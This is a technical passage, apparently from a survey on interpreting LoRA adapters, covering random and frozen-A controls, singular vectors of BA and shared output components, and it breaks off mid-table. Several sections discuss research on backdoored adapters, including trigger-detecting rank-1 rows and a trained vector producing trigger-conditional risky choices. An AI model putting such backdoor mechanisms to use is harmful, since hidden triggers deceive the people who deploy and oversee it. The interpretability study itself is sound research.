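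Some criteria separate random weights from trained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the individual dimensions of three language models and repeated the search on randomly initialised copies. None of 175 candidate features reached the required score of 0.75 in the untrained copies of Qwen and Gemma, while 11 did in the untrained copy of Mistral. An unsupervised search of 200 dimensions per model found one feature in total, with the incoherent top words "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". The untrained models still scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on average, above the 0.5 expected by chance. The paper attributes this to similarities between word vectors that pass through the random weights. A random A would probably score higher than these models because its inputs come from a trained network.

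Learned directions can also exceed a random baseline by a wide margin. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) compares two-dimensional subspaces learned for categories of behaviour with random ones of the same size. Removing the learned subspaces from a model's activations had effects 24 to 319 times as large as removing the random ones. This showed that the subspaces were learned, but they were not selective, because removing one category's subspace often affected some other category at least as much as its own.

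### Matching the null to the claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social reasoning in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing explanations against networks known to lack the claimed mechanism. It describes several ways to make one, from randomising all the weights to reinitialising a single block, and the choice depends on the claim. For an adapter, the claim is that training changed what A responds to. Randomising the whole network would remove too much, because the base model could already separate French from German before the adapter was trained.

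The right null replaces the trained A with random draws from A's initialization distribution, applies them to activations recorded in the adapted model, and keeps the rest of the pipeline the same, including the labelling model's prompt. Any structure in the activations then contributes equally to the trained and random results. Recording the activations first also avoids running the model with a random A and a B that was trained with a different A. Whether an adapter could do its task with a random A is a separate question, and answering it requires retraining B.

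The distribution from which A's entries are drawn also matters. Korznikov and colleagues also tried frozen encoders whose random rows followed the covariance of the activations, and on Gemma's layer 12 the variance explained fell from 0.475 to 0.112. A default LoRA initialises A with rows that favour no direction, so the random baseline should use rows drawn the same way.

Labelling one random row for each of the reasoning adapter's 448 components would provide an estimate of this null and only double the labelling work. If 20% of those rows were rated monosemantic, the standard error would be about two percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether the trained components' 22% is unusual.

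Shuffling the inputs' class labels gives a baseline that is easier to compute, but it only shows the result expected if the activations did not distinguish the classes at all. An untrained A applied to a trained model's activations would usually beat that baseline, so beating it doesn't show that A learned anything.

Isotropic synthetic inputs, such as Gaussian vectors that favour no direction, have the same defect. They contain no classes, clusters or oversized coordinates, so even an A that had learned a lot would produce no meaningful top contexts from them. They also make the null distribution far too narrow. At rank 16, the average squared length of Ax over many isotropic inputs has a standard deviation of 0.55% across random matrices, against 16% for inputs confined to five equally strong directions. Judged against the isotropic null, an ordinary untrained A with a 16% preference that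 arose by chance would appear to be 29 standard deviations from the mean.

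## Training with A frozen at random values

Random draws of A can show whether a trained A responds to inputs in an unusual way. They can't show whether the adapter needed that response to do its task. Answering that takes a second adapter, whose A stays at its random initial values while B trains. This frozen-A control has four steps:

1. Draw A with the ordinary adapter's recipe and seed, and never update it.
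2. Train B from zero on the same data in the same order, choosing the learning rate separately for this adapter.
3. Compare the two adapters' scores on the task.
4. Interpret the A of each adapter by the same procedure, without telling the interpreter which is which.

If both adapters use the same seed, the frozen A is identical to the ordinary adapter's A₀, so the adapters differ in whether A is trained. The frozen version needs its own learning rate search because its update can grow only through B, and a rate that suits ordinary LoRA may leave it undertrained.

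An early practical use of freezing A was the LoRA-FA method of 2023, which did it to save memory. B's gradient requires only the r numbers in Ax for each token, but A's requires x itself, so ordinary training also has to store x. In the running example, x has 4,096 numbers per token and Ax has 16. When Zhang, Ran and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B with A trained and with A frozen in *CARE-LoRA* (2026), freezing A lowered peak memory by 17%.

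### What B can do with random features

With A frozen, each layer's adapter is a linear model on r random features. Zhu and colleagues work out how good that model can be for a single layer with a squared-error loss. Suppose the task requires changing the layer's weight by ΔW, and the inputs have mean zero and covariance Σ. If the rows of the fixed A are perpendicular unit vectors, the best B is

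B* = ΔW Σ Aᵀ (A Σ Aᵀ)⁻¹.

This is ordinary least-squares regression of the required output change, ΔWx, on the projected features Ax. The formula contains Σ, so B can use correlations among the inputs. If a direction that A misses is correlated with one that A captures, B can predict the first from the second.

When the inputs span at most r dimensions, B can recover everything. Each input is then x = Fn, where F is a fixed d_in by r matrix and n is a list of r numbers. Let A′ and B′ be any trained pair. For a random A, choose

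B = B′A′F(AF)⁻¹.

Since Ax = AFn, multiplying Ax by (AF)⁻¹ recovers n, and the rest of the product turns n into B′A′x. The adapter with the random A therefore gives the same output as the trained one on every such input. This requires only that AF be invertible, which is true with probability one for a generic random A.

Real layer inputs surely occupy more than 16 dimensions, so the exact match is a limiting case. If the inputs instead spread evenly over k dimensions, with k at least r, a random A lets B account for an average fraction r/k of the required output variance. At r = 16, that is 100% for k = 16, 25% for k = 64 and 0.4% for k = 4096. A trained A could do much better. If ΔW has rank 1, the required change depends on a single input direction, and training can align one row of A with that direction, which lets B account for all of the variance at any k.

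Zhu and colleagues also prove that a random frozen A fits at least as well as a random frozen B, with high probability as the layer's width grows relative to r. The theorem does not cover how a random A compares with a trained one. Their gradient analysis extends the contrast between freezing A and freezing B to other losses. In multiclass logistic regression, training B with A frozen is exactly logistic regression on the projected inputs, and every output remains reachable. Freezing B instead confines the outputs to a random r-dimensional subspace.

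Assuming mean-zero inputs excludes the easiest case for a random A, which is a task that needs nearly the same vector added for every input.

### Scores with a random A

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large at rank 8 on seven GLUE tasks. Ordinary LoRA averaged 87.2, as did an adapter with A frozen at Kaiming-uniform random values. An adapter with B frozen as a random orthonormal matrix and A trained averaged 85.1. The frozen-A adapter scored higher than ordinary LoRA on CoLA (67.3 to 64.4) and lower on RTE (82.4 to 84.1), although scores on those tasks also varied by one or two points between runs.

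Results on other tasks were less even. In news summarisation with BART-large, a frozen-A adapter of rank 16 scored slightly lower than an ordinary adapter of rank 8, which has the same number of trainable parameters. For word overlap with the reference summary, the frozen-A adapter scored 42.9 against 43.8 on the XSum dataset and 43.7 against 44.0 on CNN/DailyMail.

For image classification, they fine-tuned a vision transformer on one environment of each dataset and tested it on the others. On the VLCS training environment, the frozen A scored 77.4% and ordinary LoRA 73.5%. On the training environment of TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs, the frozen A scored 79.9% and ordinary LoRA 87.3%. The gap was wider at one of TerraIncognita's unfamiliar locations, where the frozen A scored 16.6% and ordinary LoRA 41.4%, and doubling the rank of the frozen version did not help. Low-rank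 adapters in general struggled on TerraIncognita, where full fine-tuning reached 95.1% on the training environment, but training A still clearly made a large difference.

### Crossing the frozen matrix with its directions

*Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth, 2026) reports a more recent and much more detailed comparison, motivated by two LoRA variants, MiCA and PiCa. Both take their frozen matrix from the singular vectors of the layer's original weight W₀. MiCA freezes B and uses the vectors with the smallest singular values (the minor band), while PiCa freezes A and uses those with the largest (the dominant band). A difference in accuracy between them could come from either choice, so the study trained all four combinations of frozen matrix and band.

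They had two main tasks. The first was OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 49 optimiser steps. The other, which they call the format task, asks Llama-3.2-1B to rewrite the named entities of a sentence as a fixed one-line JSON structure, with 274 steps of training. An answer counts as correct if its format is correct, whatever entities it lists. They adapted seven matrices in every block at ranks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, chose a learning rate for each configuration on separate validation data, and usually averaged over eight seeds. At rank 2, the test accuracies were:

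| Configuration | Format task | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 42.20% |
| B frozen, dominant band | 64.96% | 44.65% |
| B frozen, minor band | 57.92% | 42.55% |
| A frozen, dominant band | 77.08% | 53.25% |
| A frozen, minor band | 78.32% | 52.65% |
| Ordinary LoRA of similar size | 80.07% | 54.97% |

Freezing A lowered scores far less than freezing B, and the choice of band made little difference to a frozen A. But none of these rows is the random frozen-A control, because singular vectors of W₀ are not random. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth also ran that control, freezing A at the default Kaiming-uniform draw that their ordinary LoRAs start from. It scored 9.62 to 18.42 points higher than the two B-frozen configurations across the two tasks. They report only these differences, which match the table if the random A scored about 76.3% on the format task and 54.3% on OpenBookQA.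 That would put the random directions within about two points of the singular ones on both tasks.

The ordinary LoRA adapter in the table has rank 1, half the rank of the others, to match their number of trainable parameters, and it still scored highest. A comparison at equal rank and from the same start is closer to the control needed. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth ran one on OpenBookQA by taking the configurations on the dominant band and training the frozen matrix too. Unfreezing A gained 1.38 points, and unfreezing B gained 11.40.

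The rank-1 results bear on the argument that a rank-1 adapter must learn its selectivity in the single row a. With a fixed at the leading singular vector of each weight matrix, accuracy on OpenBookQA was 53.50%, compared with 54.97% for the ordinary rank-1 adapter in the table. The adapter therefore gained 11.3 points over the base model without learning a from the task, while ordinary training gained 12.8. The two figures come from separate experiments, but the difference is small enough that learning a can't have been essential here.

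Both main tasks may be unusually easy to learn with a random A. The format task rewards only the right structure. On OpenBookQA, the base model already scores 76.60% if the prompt lists the options by letter, so much of the gain from 42.20% probably comes from adapting to how answers are scored. An update that is nearly the same for every input could produce much of the improvement on either task.

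GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a harder task. With Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8, ordinary LoRA scored 65.10%. Freezing A on the dominant and minor bands gave 64.83% and 64.23%, and freezing B gave 60.20% and 57.34%. The experiment did not include a random A. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth chose it after seeing results from a smaller model, but they fixed its tests in advance.

The advantage of freezing A over freezing B shrinks as the rank grows. It was about 7 points on OpenBookQA at rank 8 and 1.0 to 1.4 points on both main tasks at rank 64, where no difference was statistically reliable. With 64 directions available, it seems to matter little which matrix is trained. At high rank, a good score with A frozen is therefore not evidence that A has a special role, since the adapter might do about as well with B frozen.

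### Which input directions a frozen A needs

Although random values work, the contents of A can still affect performance. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth froze A on directions in which the task's inputs have only small components. For each layer, they computed the second-moment matrix of the inputs (the average of xxᵀ) and built A from the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. This adapter reached 46.1% on OpenBookQA, against 54.5% for one built from the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. On the format task, it scored 15 points below an adapter with B frozen, partly because two of its eight runs collapsed.

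So A has to capture some of the variation in the inputs, and a random A does. On OpenBookQA, a random A has an implied score of 54.3%, almost the same as the 54.5% from using the directions in which the inputs are largest.

They also tested whether the input directions that training finds are better than the ones in the original weight. For each task they averaged the updates BA of ordinary LoRAs over eight seeds and took the leading right singular vectors of the average as the learned directions. Freezing A on those directions beat the dominant band by 4.82 points on the format task but made no detectable difference on OpenBookQA. They then varied the squared cosine between the frozen and learned directions in steps from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose with the squared cosine on the format task, but the result was not significant after their correction for multiple tests. They detected no rise on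 OpenBookQA.

The same experiment on the output side gave a much stronger result. When B was frozen with directions whose squared cosine with the learned output directions was only one quarter, training recovered 91% of the accuracy gap to ordinary LoRA on OpenBookQA and 87% on the format task.

The 4.82 points are evidence that some input directions are better than others, but they don't show that the A matrices had learned them. After one step of gradient descent from the default initialization, BA is −ηGA₀ᵀA₀. A₀ᵀA₀ differs between seeds, but its average over many seeds is a multiple of the identity. The average of BA over seeds therefore tends towards a multiple of −G, whose input directions come from the data, even if every A stayed at its initial values.

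The asymmetry may arise because the useful output directions change more during training than the useful input directions do. Only a trained B can follow those changes. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth measured how much the gradient's leading subspace at the first step of training an ordinary LoRA overlapped with the one at the last step, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected of random subspaces and 1 means the subspaces are identical. On OpenBookQA, the score was 0.415 on the input side and 0.108 on the output side. On the format task, the scores were 0.190 and 0.059.

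This fits the drop in performance from freezing B, but it doesn't explain the result with a random A. Stable input directions would help an A that started on them, but a random A at rank 2 starts with almost none of them. The measurements also come from only one run per task. Freezing A on the input directions of the first gradient gained 0.96 points over the dominant band, too small to distinguish from zero, while the learned directions gained 3.85 points in the same experiment. The explanation remains open.

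### Evidence that a fixed A has a cost

Several results suggest that training A can help. On the format task, an ordinary LoRA trained with LoRA+, which gives B a higher learning rate than A, beat a LoRA with A frozen on the dominant band by 3.01 points (interval 0.06 to 6.07). The difference isn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but it suggests that default LoRA is sometimes a weak baseline, which can make a frozen A look better than it should.

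Quadrupling the training budget on OpenBookQA widened the gap between frozen A and ordinary LoRA. Accuracy with A frozen on the dominant band fell from 53.25% to 46.73%, while ordinary LoRA fell from 54.97% to 53.27%. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth suspect overfitting but did not test for it. But on the format task, freezing A still worked much better than freezing B at sixteen times the budget.

The least-squares analysis of Zhu and colleagues also poorly predicted how far training with A frozen would outperform training with B frozen. Across 40 configurations, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured leads was −0.36, so the lead tended to be smaller where the analysis predicted a larger one. The analysis gets the sign of the asymmetry right, but something else must set its size in these networks.

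Zhang and colleagues argue directly that a fixed A is the bottleneck. If A never moves, the random draw fixes its row space for the whole of training, and B can only choose what to do within it. Their method, CARE-LoRA, keeps most of the memory savings of LoRA-FA but lets A learn. It stores Ax in place of x, estimates x from Ax by least squares, and uses the estimate to compute an approximate gradient for A. At rank 8 the average scores were:

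| Model and tasks | Ordinary LoRA | A frozen | CARE-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, five GLUE tasks | 85.24 | 80.97 | 85.22 |
| T5-Base, five SuperGLUE tasks | 77.81 | 70.81 | 78.18 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics, code and instructions | 53.74 | 49.87 | 53.12 |

These gaps are much larger than the one Zhu and colleagues found on GLUE, and the learning rate may be part of the reason. All the methods used the same rate on each task, 0.0005 for T5-Base, so the rate was not chosen separately for the frozen A. The gaps were at most 1.3 points on MNLI, QNLI and SST-2, which have large training sets. They were about 12 points on COPA and CB, which have only a few hundred training examples each and so give an undertrained adapter few steps to catch up. A rate that was too low for the frozen version would produce this pattern, but a real need for a better A when data are scarce might also produce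 it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The approximate gradient offers a clue about what a trainable A gains. Written in the usual notation, and leaving out a small stabilising term, it is

KAS,

where S is the sum of xxᵀ over the tokens in the batch and K is an r by r matrix. The errors on the task enter only through K, which mixes the rows of AS. Each of those rows is a weighted sum of the batch's inputs, with each input weighted by its dot product with a row of the current A. The inputs thus determine which new directions can enter A's row space at each step, and the task determines only how to combine them.

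An exact gradient can single out the inputs on which a stronger response would lower the loss. CARE-LoRA's approximate gradient is much more restricted, yet training with it roughly matched ordinary LoRA. So much of what A gains from training on these tasks may be a better fit to directions in which the layer's inputs are generally large. That would be useful, but it wouldn't make the adapter input-selective in the causal sense. This explanation is untested, and the approximate gradient did agree fairly well with the exact one, with a cosine above 0.6 throughout a mathematics run on Mistral-7B.

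However, freezing A had a side effect that suggests training may give A some selectivity. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth trained models on OpenBookQA at rank 16, then measured the change in their perplexity, the usual measure of prediction error, on ordinary Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose by 132% and 234% with A frozen on the two bands, compared with 26% and 33% with B frozen and 32% with ordinary LoRA. A was trained in all the adapters with smaller increases, so perhaps it learned to respond weakly to text unlike the training questions.

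On the format task at rank 2, when the adapters were matched for accuracy on the dominant band, freezing A harmed performance on Wikipedia text less than freezing B did. But the configurations also differed in their learning rates, and a larger update would harm performance on unrelated text regardless of which inputs A responds to. Comparing the length of BAx on training questions and on Wikipedia text would test for selectivity, since a larger update alone would raise both in proportion.

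### Why equal scores don't settle selectivity

If an adapter with A frozen at random values performs as well as one with a trained A, the task did not require training A. The trained A may still have learned something, because gradient descent changes A whenever doing so lowers the loss, even if training B alone could have lowered it just as far.

In the rank-1 backdoor adapters of De Schamphelaere and colleagues, the down-projection a had learned to detect the trigger. If someone retrained these adapters with a frozen at random values and every backdoor still worked, that would show that the backdoors don't need a learned detector, but the original adapters would still contain one.

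A lower score with A frozen is just as ambiguous. It shows that training A helped, but the improvement may have come from a better fit to all of the layer's inputs, which is consistent with the CARE-LoRA results, or from faster optimisation.

Testing for selectivity therefore depends on the fourth step of the control, which is to interpret both adapters in the same way. Zhu and colleagues, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth, and Zhang and colleagues compare adapters by their scores and resource use, but none interprets both a frozen A and a trained one.

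The reasoning adapter with 448 rank-1 components would be a good candidate for retraining with each a frozen at its initial values, then repeating the labelling. If the frozen components were rated monosemantic as often as the trained ones, the rating would reflect the inputs. If they were rated monosemantic much less often, the trained rows would have learned something the labeller can detect. Either conclusion would hold regardless of how many problems the retrained adapter solved.

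Retraining takes more compute than applying random rows to recorded activations, but it also allows causal tests, because each b has adapted to its own random a and removing a component therefore has a meaningful effect. One could run the same test on the sparse adapters of Masiak and colleagues, in which a small share of the components was enough to produce a backdoor. If the backdoor were just as concentrated in a version trained with A frozen, that concentration would not require learned rows in A.

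## Reading an adapter's inputs from B or from the product BA

A row of A can look selective but hardly affect the model if B gives it little weight. A researcher can avoid this problem by checking which inputs the whole update, BA, responds to. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) derives LoRA's gradients and notes that the loss depends on A and B only through their product.

*When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) uses this in its method, PivotLoRA, which interrupts training once to replace A's rows with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same row space, and adjusts B to match. Labels for the old rows would no longer apply, but the product changed by less than one part in a million in every run, so the adapter behaved as before.

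### How B weights what A reads

Leaving the scaling factor aside, the squared length of the adapter's response to x is

‖BAx‖² = xᵀAᵀ(BᵀB)Ax.

Ax holds the r values that A computes from the input, and BᵀB is an r by r matrix that weights them. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of B's columns, and the others are the dot products between columns. If the columns are perpendicular and equally long, the response is proportional to the length of Ax. Otherwise, B amplifies some combinations of values and suppresses others. For example, if columns b₁ and b₂ are identical, the first two values affect the output only through their sum. If an input makes one 5 and the other −5, their contributions cancel.

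*SEQR* (2025), a method for choosing among adapters, uses a cheaper form of the same quantity. A QR decomposition writes B as Q_B R_B, where Q_B has perpendicular unit columns and R_B is r by r. Since multiplying by Q_B preserves lengths,

‖BAx‖ = ‖R_B Ax‖.

In the running example, this replaces a 4096 by 16 matrix with a 16 by 16 one. R_B A is also more useful to inspect than A, because it includes B's weighting of A's rows.

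### The singular vectors of BA

The singular value decomposition writes the product as

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

An input of length 1 along v₁ produces an output of length σ₁ along u₁, the largest response to any input of that length. Each later vᵢ likewise produces an output of length σᵢ along uᵢ, with the σ's in decreasing order, and the v's are all perpendicular. Unlike the rows of A, these directions depend only on the product BA. They are unique up to sign unless two of the σ's are equal.

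Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, compute the decomposition without ever forming BA:

1. Write B as Q_B R_B and Aᵀ as Q_A R_A with two QR decompositions.
2. Multiply the small factors to get the r by r matrix M = R_B R_Aᵀ.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of M. Its singular values are those of BA.
4. Multiply M's left singular vectors by Q_B to get the u's, and its right singular vectors by Q_A to get the v's.

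The number of multiplications grows as (d_out + d_in)r² + r³, or about 2.1 million in the running example. Multiplying out BA would take about 268 million multiplications before any decomposition could begin.

A small example shows how much B can change the result. Let A have rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let B have columns (3, 1, 0) and (2, 9, 0). Then M has rows (6.32, 4.74) and (0, 7.91), and its singular values are 10 and 5. The table shows the response to five inputs of length 1:

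| Input | Length of Ax | Length of BAx |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 6.3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 9.2 |
| v₁ = (1, 2, 0)/√5 | 1.26 | 10 |
| v₂ = (2, −1, 0)/√5 | 1.84 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

A weights the first coordinate twice as strongly as the second, but the adapter responds more strongly to the second. It responds most strongly to the direction v₁, which is neither row of A. As the last line shows, no B can make the adapter respond to the third coordinate, because A gives that coordinate zero weight.

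Han and colleagues used the decomposition to predict properties of an adapter from its file alone. In one task, they predicted the facial attributes in the photographs used to train each image-generator adapter. Guessing scores 50% on this task, and ordinary networks given the raw A and B matrices scored between 49% and 61%. W2T scored 89.6%. GLNet, a network designed to ignore the choice of factors, scored 89.5%, so most of the gain came from removing the ambiguity in that choice, which either method does. On adapters trained on text expressing particular emotions, W2T scored 61% and every other method scored close to guessing.

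Adapter weights therefore hold information about the training data. But W2T combines each input direction with its output direction and singular value before making a prediction, so these scores can't show how much the input directions contributed. Most of the information might come from the output directions.

Some methods for choosing adapters use only the input directions. Arrow, from *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (2024), represents each adapter by v₁ and scores an input by the absolute value of its dot product with v₁. In the small example, Arrow would give v₂ a score of zero, although the adapter's output for v₂ has length 5. *SpectR* (2025) keeps all the right singular vectors. If each dot product is multiplied by its σ, as in SEQR's proof, the vector of these products has the same length as BAx. Without the σ's, its length is that of x's projection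 onto A's row space, which doesn't depend on B.

*Towards Modular LLMs* also reports that an adapter's response is larger on inputs from its own task. B can produce this effect even if A is random, as with the scores LoGo uses to choose adapters.

### Why the product can't escape A's row space

Every v is a weighted sum of A's rows. At rank 1, A has only one row, so v₁ is that row scaled to length 1, as *Towards Modular LLMs* notes. For the 448 rank-1 components in the reasoning adapter, multiplying by B would change how strongly each component acts but not which inputs it responds to most strongly. If the seed determines A's row, it also determines the product's input direction.

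At higher ranks B has a choice, but only within the row space. Suppose a task depends on one input direction v of length 1, and A is still random. The closest direction that B can select is the projection Pv, whose cosine with v is typically

√(r/d_in) = √(16/4096) = 0.0625.

Early training finds this direction. While A stays near A₀, the update under plain gradient descent is, as before, the summed gradient multiplied by A₀ᵀA₀:

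BA = −η(ΣG)A₀ᵀA₀.

*GoRA* (2025) describes this as compression, in which A₀ᵀ compresses the gradients to r columns, B accumulates them, and A₀ expands them again. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* adds that this scales each direction in the row space by the square of A's corresponding singular value. For an untrained A in the running example, the squares of the largest and smallest singular values differ by less than 30%, so A₀ᵀA₀ is close to P/3. The update is roughly the summed gradient projected onto a random subspace.

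Now let the gradient depend on a single input direction, so that ΣG = σuvᵀ. The update becomes

BA ≈ −(ησ/3) u(Pv)ᵀ.

Its output direction is u, as in full fine-tuning. Its input direction is Pv, which has a cosine of about 0.06 with the direction the task depends on.

A cosine of 0.06 is hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher chose v. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016, so 0.06 would stand out if the researcher had chosen v in advance. But if the researcher compared the adapter's input direction with 10,000 unrelated concept directions, the best match would typically be about that close by chance.

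The adapter can still work well. At rank 16, its response to v is typically √16 = 4 times as strong as its response to a perpendicular input of the same length, because Pv has a small component in each of very many directions and any one perpendicular input overlaps little with it. B only has to be large enough to turn a small reading into a useful output.

The size of A₀ᵀA₀ determines how much larger it must be. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* writes the early update as the true gradient G plus a noise term, G(A₀ᵀA₀ − I), where I is the identity matrix. It finds that with Kaiming-uniform values the noise nearly cancels the gradient, which slows learning. In the running example, A₀ᵀA₀ averages to I/768, so the update is on average only 1/768 of the true gradient. A scaling factor of 2 raises that to 1/192, because the factor is squared. A higher learning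 rate can compensate for this shrinkage, and Adam largely removes it by rescaling each step.

The same calculation predicts that two adapters trained with different seeds both learn the output direction u, but their input directions are P₁v and P₂v, where P₁ and P₂ project onto different random subspaces. The cosine between those input directions is 0.004 on average and typically varies by 0.016, so they look unrelated even though both adapters learned from the same v. Using the product BA removes the ambiguity within one adapter, but its input directions still depend on the seed.

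These results depend on the default initialisation. *LoRA-GA²* collects gradients over a short training path and initialises A with their main right singular vectors. Such an adapter can have v in its row space from the first step, so its product could align with v even if training never changed A. Comparing products between base models is even harder. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) derives conditions under which updates for the same task are nearly perpendicular on different models, because a model can rotate its query and key vectors together without changing its attention weights.

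### What B shows by itself

Because training supplies all of B's output directions, tasks that call for different outputs should produce different B matrices.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this to group clients by task in *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning*. They briefly trained two clients on SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive) and two on QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question). The cosines between B matrices were high for clients with the same task and much lower for clients with different tasks. The cosines between A matrices showed no consistent relation to the task. They found a similar pattern in BA, but preferred B because they considered the full product too computationally demanding to compare.

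There is a cheap way to compare products. The dot product of B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, treated as long lists of numbers, equals the sum of all entries of

(B₁ᵀB₂) × (A₁A₂ᵀ),

where × multiplies the two r by r matrices entry by entry. This formula also explains why B and BA gave the same pattern. If two clients start from the same A₀ and hardly move it, A₁A₂ᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity, and comparing products amounts to comparing B matrices. If they start from different seeds, A₁A₂ᵀ is close to zero, and the products look unrelated whatever the tasks. The entrywise cosine between B matrices has the same weakness, as Du and colleagues found when they gave each client its own A. Comparing the column spaces of B with the overlap avoids it.

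B can show which task an adapter was trained on but not which inputs the adapter responds to, because pairing the same B with a different random A would give an adapter that responds to other inputs.

For each adapted layer, *LoRAWeaver* (2026) averages the hidden states of example inputs to get a mean μ, and describes the adapter by the direction of BAμ. This direction depends on A but lies in the output space. It describes what the adapter adds to its typical inputs, but doesn't show whether the adapter adds less to other inputs.

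### Nearly the same vector for every input

Direct measurements suggest that many adapters add much the same output whatever the input. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks whose training data imply a fact without stating it. For example, one dataset always rewards the risky choice, and the test is whether the model then describes itself as risk-taking.

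The nearly parallel outputs for a training example and the Trafalgar passage came from a rank-64 adapter on a single MLP matrix in one layer. An adapter with 64 output directions available was using one, so its output was close to

BAx = s(x)u,

with all the dependence on the input in the single number s(x). That fits an adapter that adds a constant vector, but it also fits a sharp detector whose output always points the same way.

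Replacing the adapter with a constant vector helps to distinguish these possibilities. On a task about an unnamed numerical function, the average of the vectors the adapter added matched the adapter in early layers, although its results varied more and generalised less well. The basic effect there therefore didn't require s(x) to vary.

Even behaviour that depends on a trigger may not need a selective adapter. In the paper's backdoor task, the model had to make risky choices only if a trigger was present. The researchers trained one vector and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. Accuracy on new prompts of the same kind was close to 100%. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so it has an effect only when there is a trigger to attend to. When they restored the last token's original query vectors in all layers,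 the backdoor stopped working.

The rank-1 backdoor adapters of De Schamphelaere and colleagues did contain their triggers, so training can produce either kind of mechanism. Conditional behaviour alone doesn't show which one an adapter uses.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* measured sizes as well as directions, over many more adapters. It splits a rank-8 adapter's output at each matrix into two parts:

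BAx = BAμ + BA(x − μ),

where μ is the average input and the first part is the shared component. On 17 question-answering and classification tasks, the shared component held 89% of the output's energy, the same share as on the nine trained behaviours.

The paper then ran the adapters with only one of the two parts. The table gives the share of the adapter's improvement over the base model that survived:

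| Benchmarks | Only the shared component | Shared component removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Four styles, such as answering in French | 88% | 33% |
| Three transformations, such as repeating the input | 92% | 57% |
| Two arbitrary mappings, such as a letter cipher | 74% | 26% |

The two columns can add up to more than 100% because either part alone may produce the right answer. On the tasks, two other ways of removing the shared component preserved 84% and 75% of the gain, so a small input-specific part can still be useful.

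An adapter most needs to distinguish inputs when it is trained on the mappings, because the base model can't have learned an arbitrary rule. When the researchers trained adapters on larger lookup tables, the shared component alone preserved 76% of the gain with 100 entries but only 14% with 500. The average of 89% therefore doesn't apply to every kind of training, and an adapter that has to store many separate facts depends on differences between inputs.

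The paper took each input at the last token of the prompt, which also raises the figure. If every prompt ends with the same template text, the first layer receives the same vector each time, and no adapter there could respond differently from one prompt to the next. On the tasks, the shared component held over 99% of the energy in the first tenth of the layers. In the last tenth, it fell to between 84% and 87% for the attention output and MLP matrices. A claim about selectivity is best tested in late layers, at tokens where the inputs differ.

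### How a random A can carry the shared component

A random A can support a constant output m if the inputs have a large mean. With A still at A₀, B can be

B = m(A₀μ)ᵀ / ‖A₀μ‖²,

which turns the reading of the average input, A₀μ, into exactly m. For any other input x = μ + δ, the adapter adds

m × (1 + (A₀μ · A₀δ)/‖A₀μ‖²).

The fraction measures how much the response departs from the constant. If δ is perpendicular to μ and has the same length, the fraction's typical size is 1/√r, or 0.25 at rank 16.

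This B suppresses most of the variation between inputs. When μ and δ are equally long, the mean accounts for half the energy of the inputs but about r/(r + 1) of the energy of the output, which is 94% at rank 16 and 89% at rank 8. The 89% matches the paper's average by coincidence, since real inputs won't have exactly this ratio of μ to δ. But the calculation shows that an adapter could put 89% of its energy into the shared component even if A was never trained.

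*On Potentiality and Actuality* supports this with a control. The researchers gave untrained LoRAs random weights and measured how they changed the hidden states after each layer. On the tasks, the changes had an average cosine of 0.84 with their own mean, compared with 0.91 for trained LoRAs. On the behaviours, the average was 0.66 for random LoRAs and 0.84 for trained ones. Much of the agreement between inputs therefore comes from the base model's activations.

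Training had a far larger effect on the direction of the shared change. The paper also trained a single constant vector for each layer as an alternative to LoRA. On the tasks, the trained LoRA's shared change had a cosine of 0.64 with that vector, compared with 0.06 for a random LoRA. On the behaviours, the cosines were 0.53 and 0.07. The adapter had learned what to add, which is information about its output. Finding out whether it had also learned when to add it requires examining s(x), or more generally BA(x − μ).

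### Comparing response profiles across seeds

This suggests a measurement that uses the whole adapter and removes the part a random A carries most easily:

1. Record the layer's inputs for a large and varied collection of texts, and use the same recorded inputs for every adapter.
2. Compute BAx for each input and subtract the average over the collection.
3. Record the size of what remains for each input. This list is the adapter's response profile.
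4. Correlate the profiles of adapters trained on the same task with different seeds.
5. Do the same for frozen-A controls trained with those seeds.

If the outputs are nearly parallel, their signed components along the common direction are more informative than their lengths. Subtracting the average doesn't hide a real preference, because it doesn't change the difference between any two inputs.

Response profiles can be compared between seeds even when the matrices can't. Two adapters may use different combinations of different random rows and still respond most to the same texts. If their profiles are unrelated, the response patterns came from the seeds, and a label based on the texts one adapter responds to most is unlikely to describe what it learned from the task.

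Agreement between seeds is not sufficient evidence that A learned anything, however. Take the early update with a single task direction v, and suppose that the inputs, after subtracting their mean, spread evenly over k dimensions that include v. Even if A never moves, the signed profiles of two seeds have a correlation of about

r/(r + k − 1).

| Dimensions of the inputs, k | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
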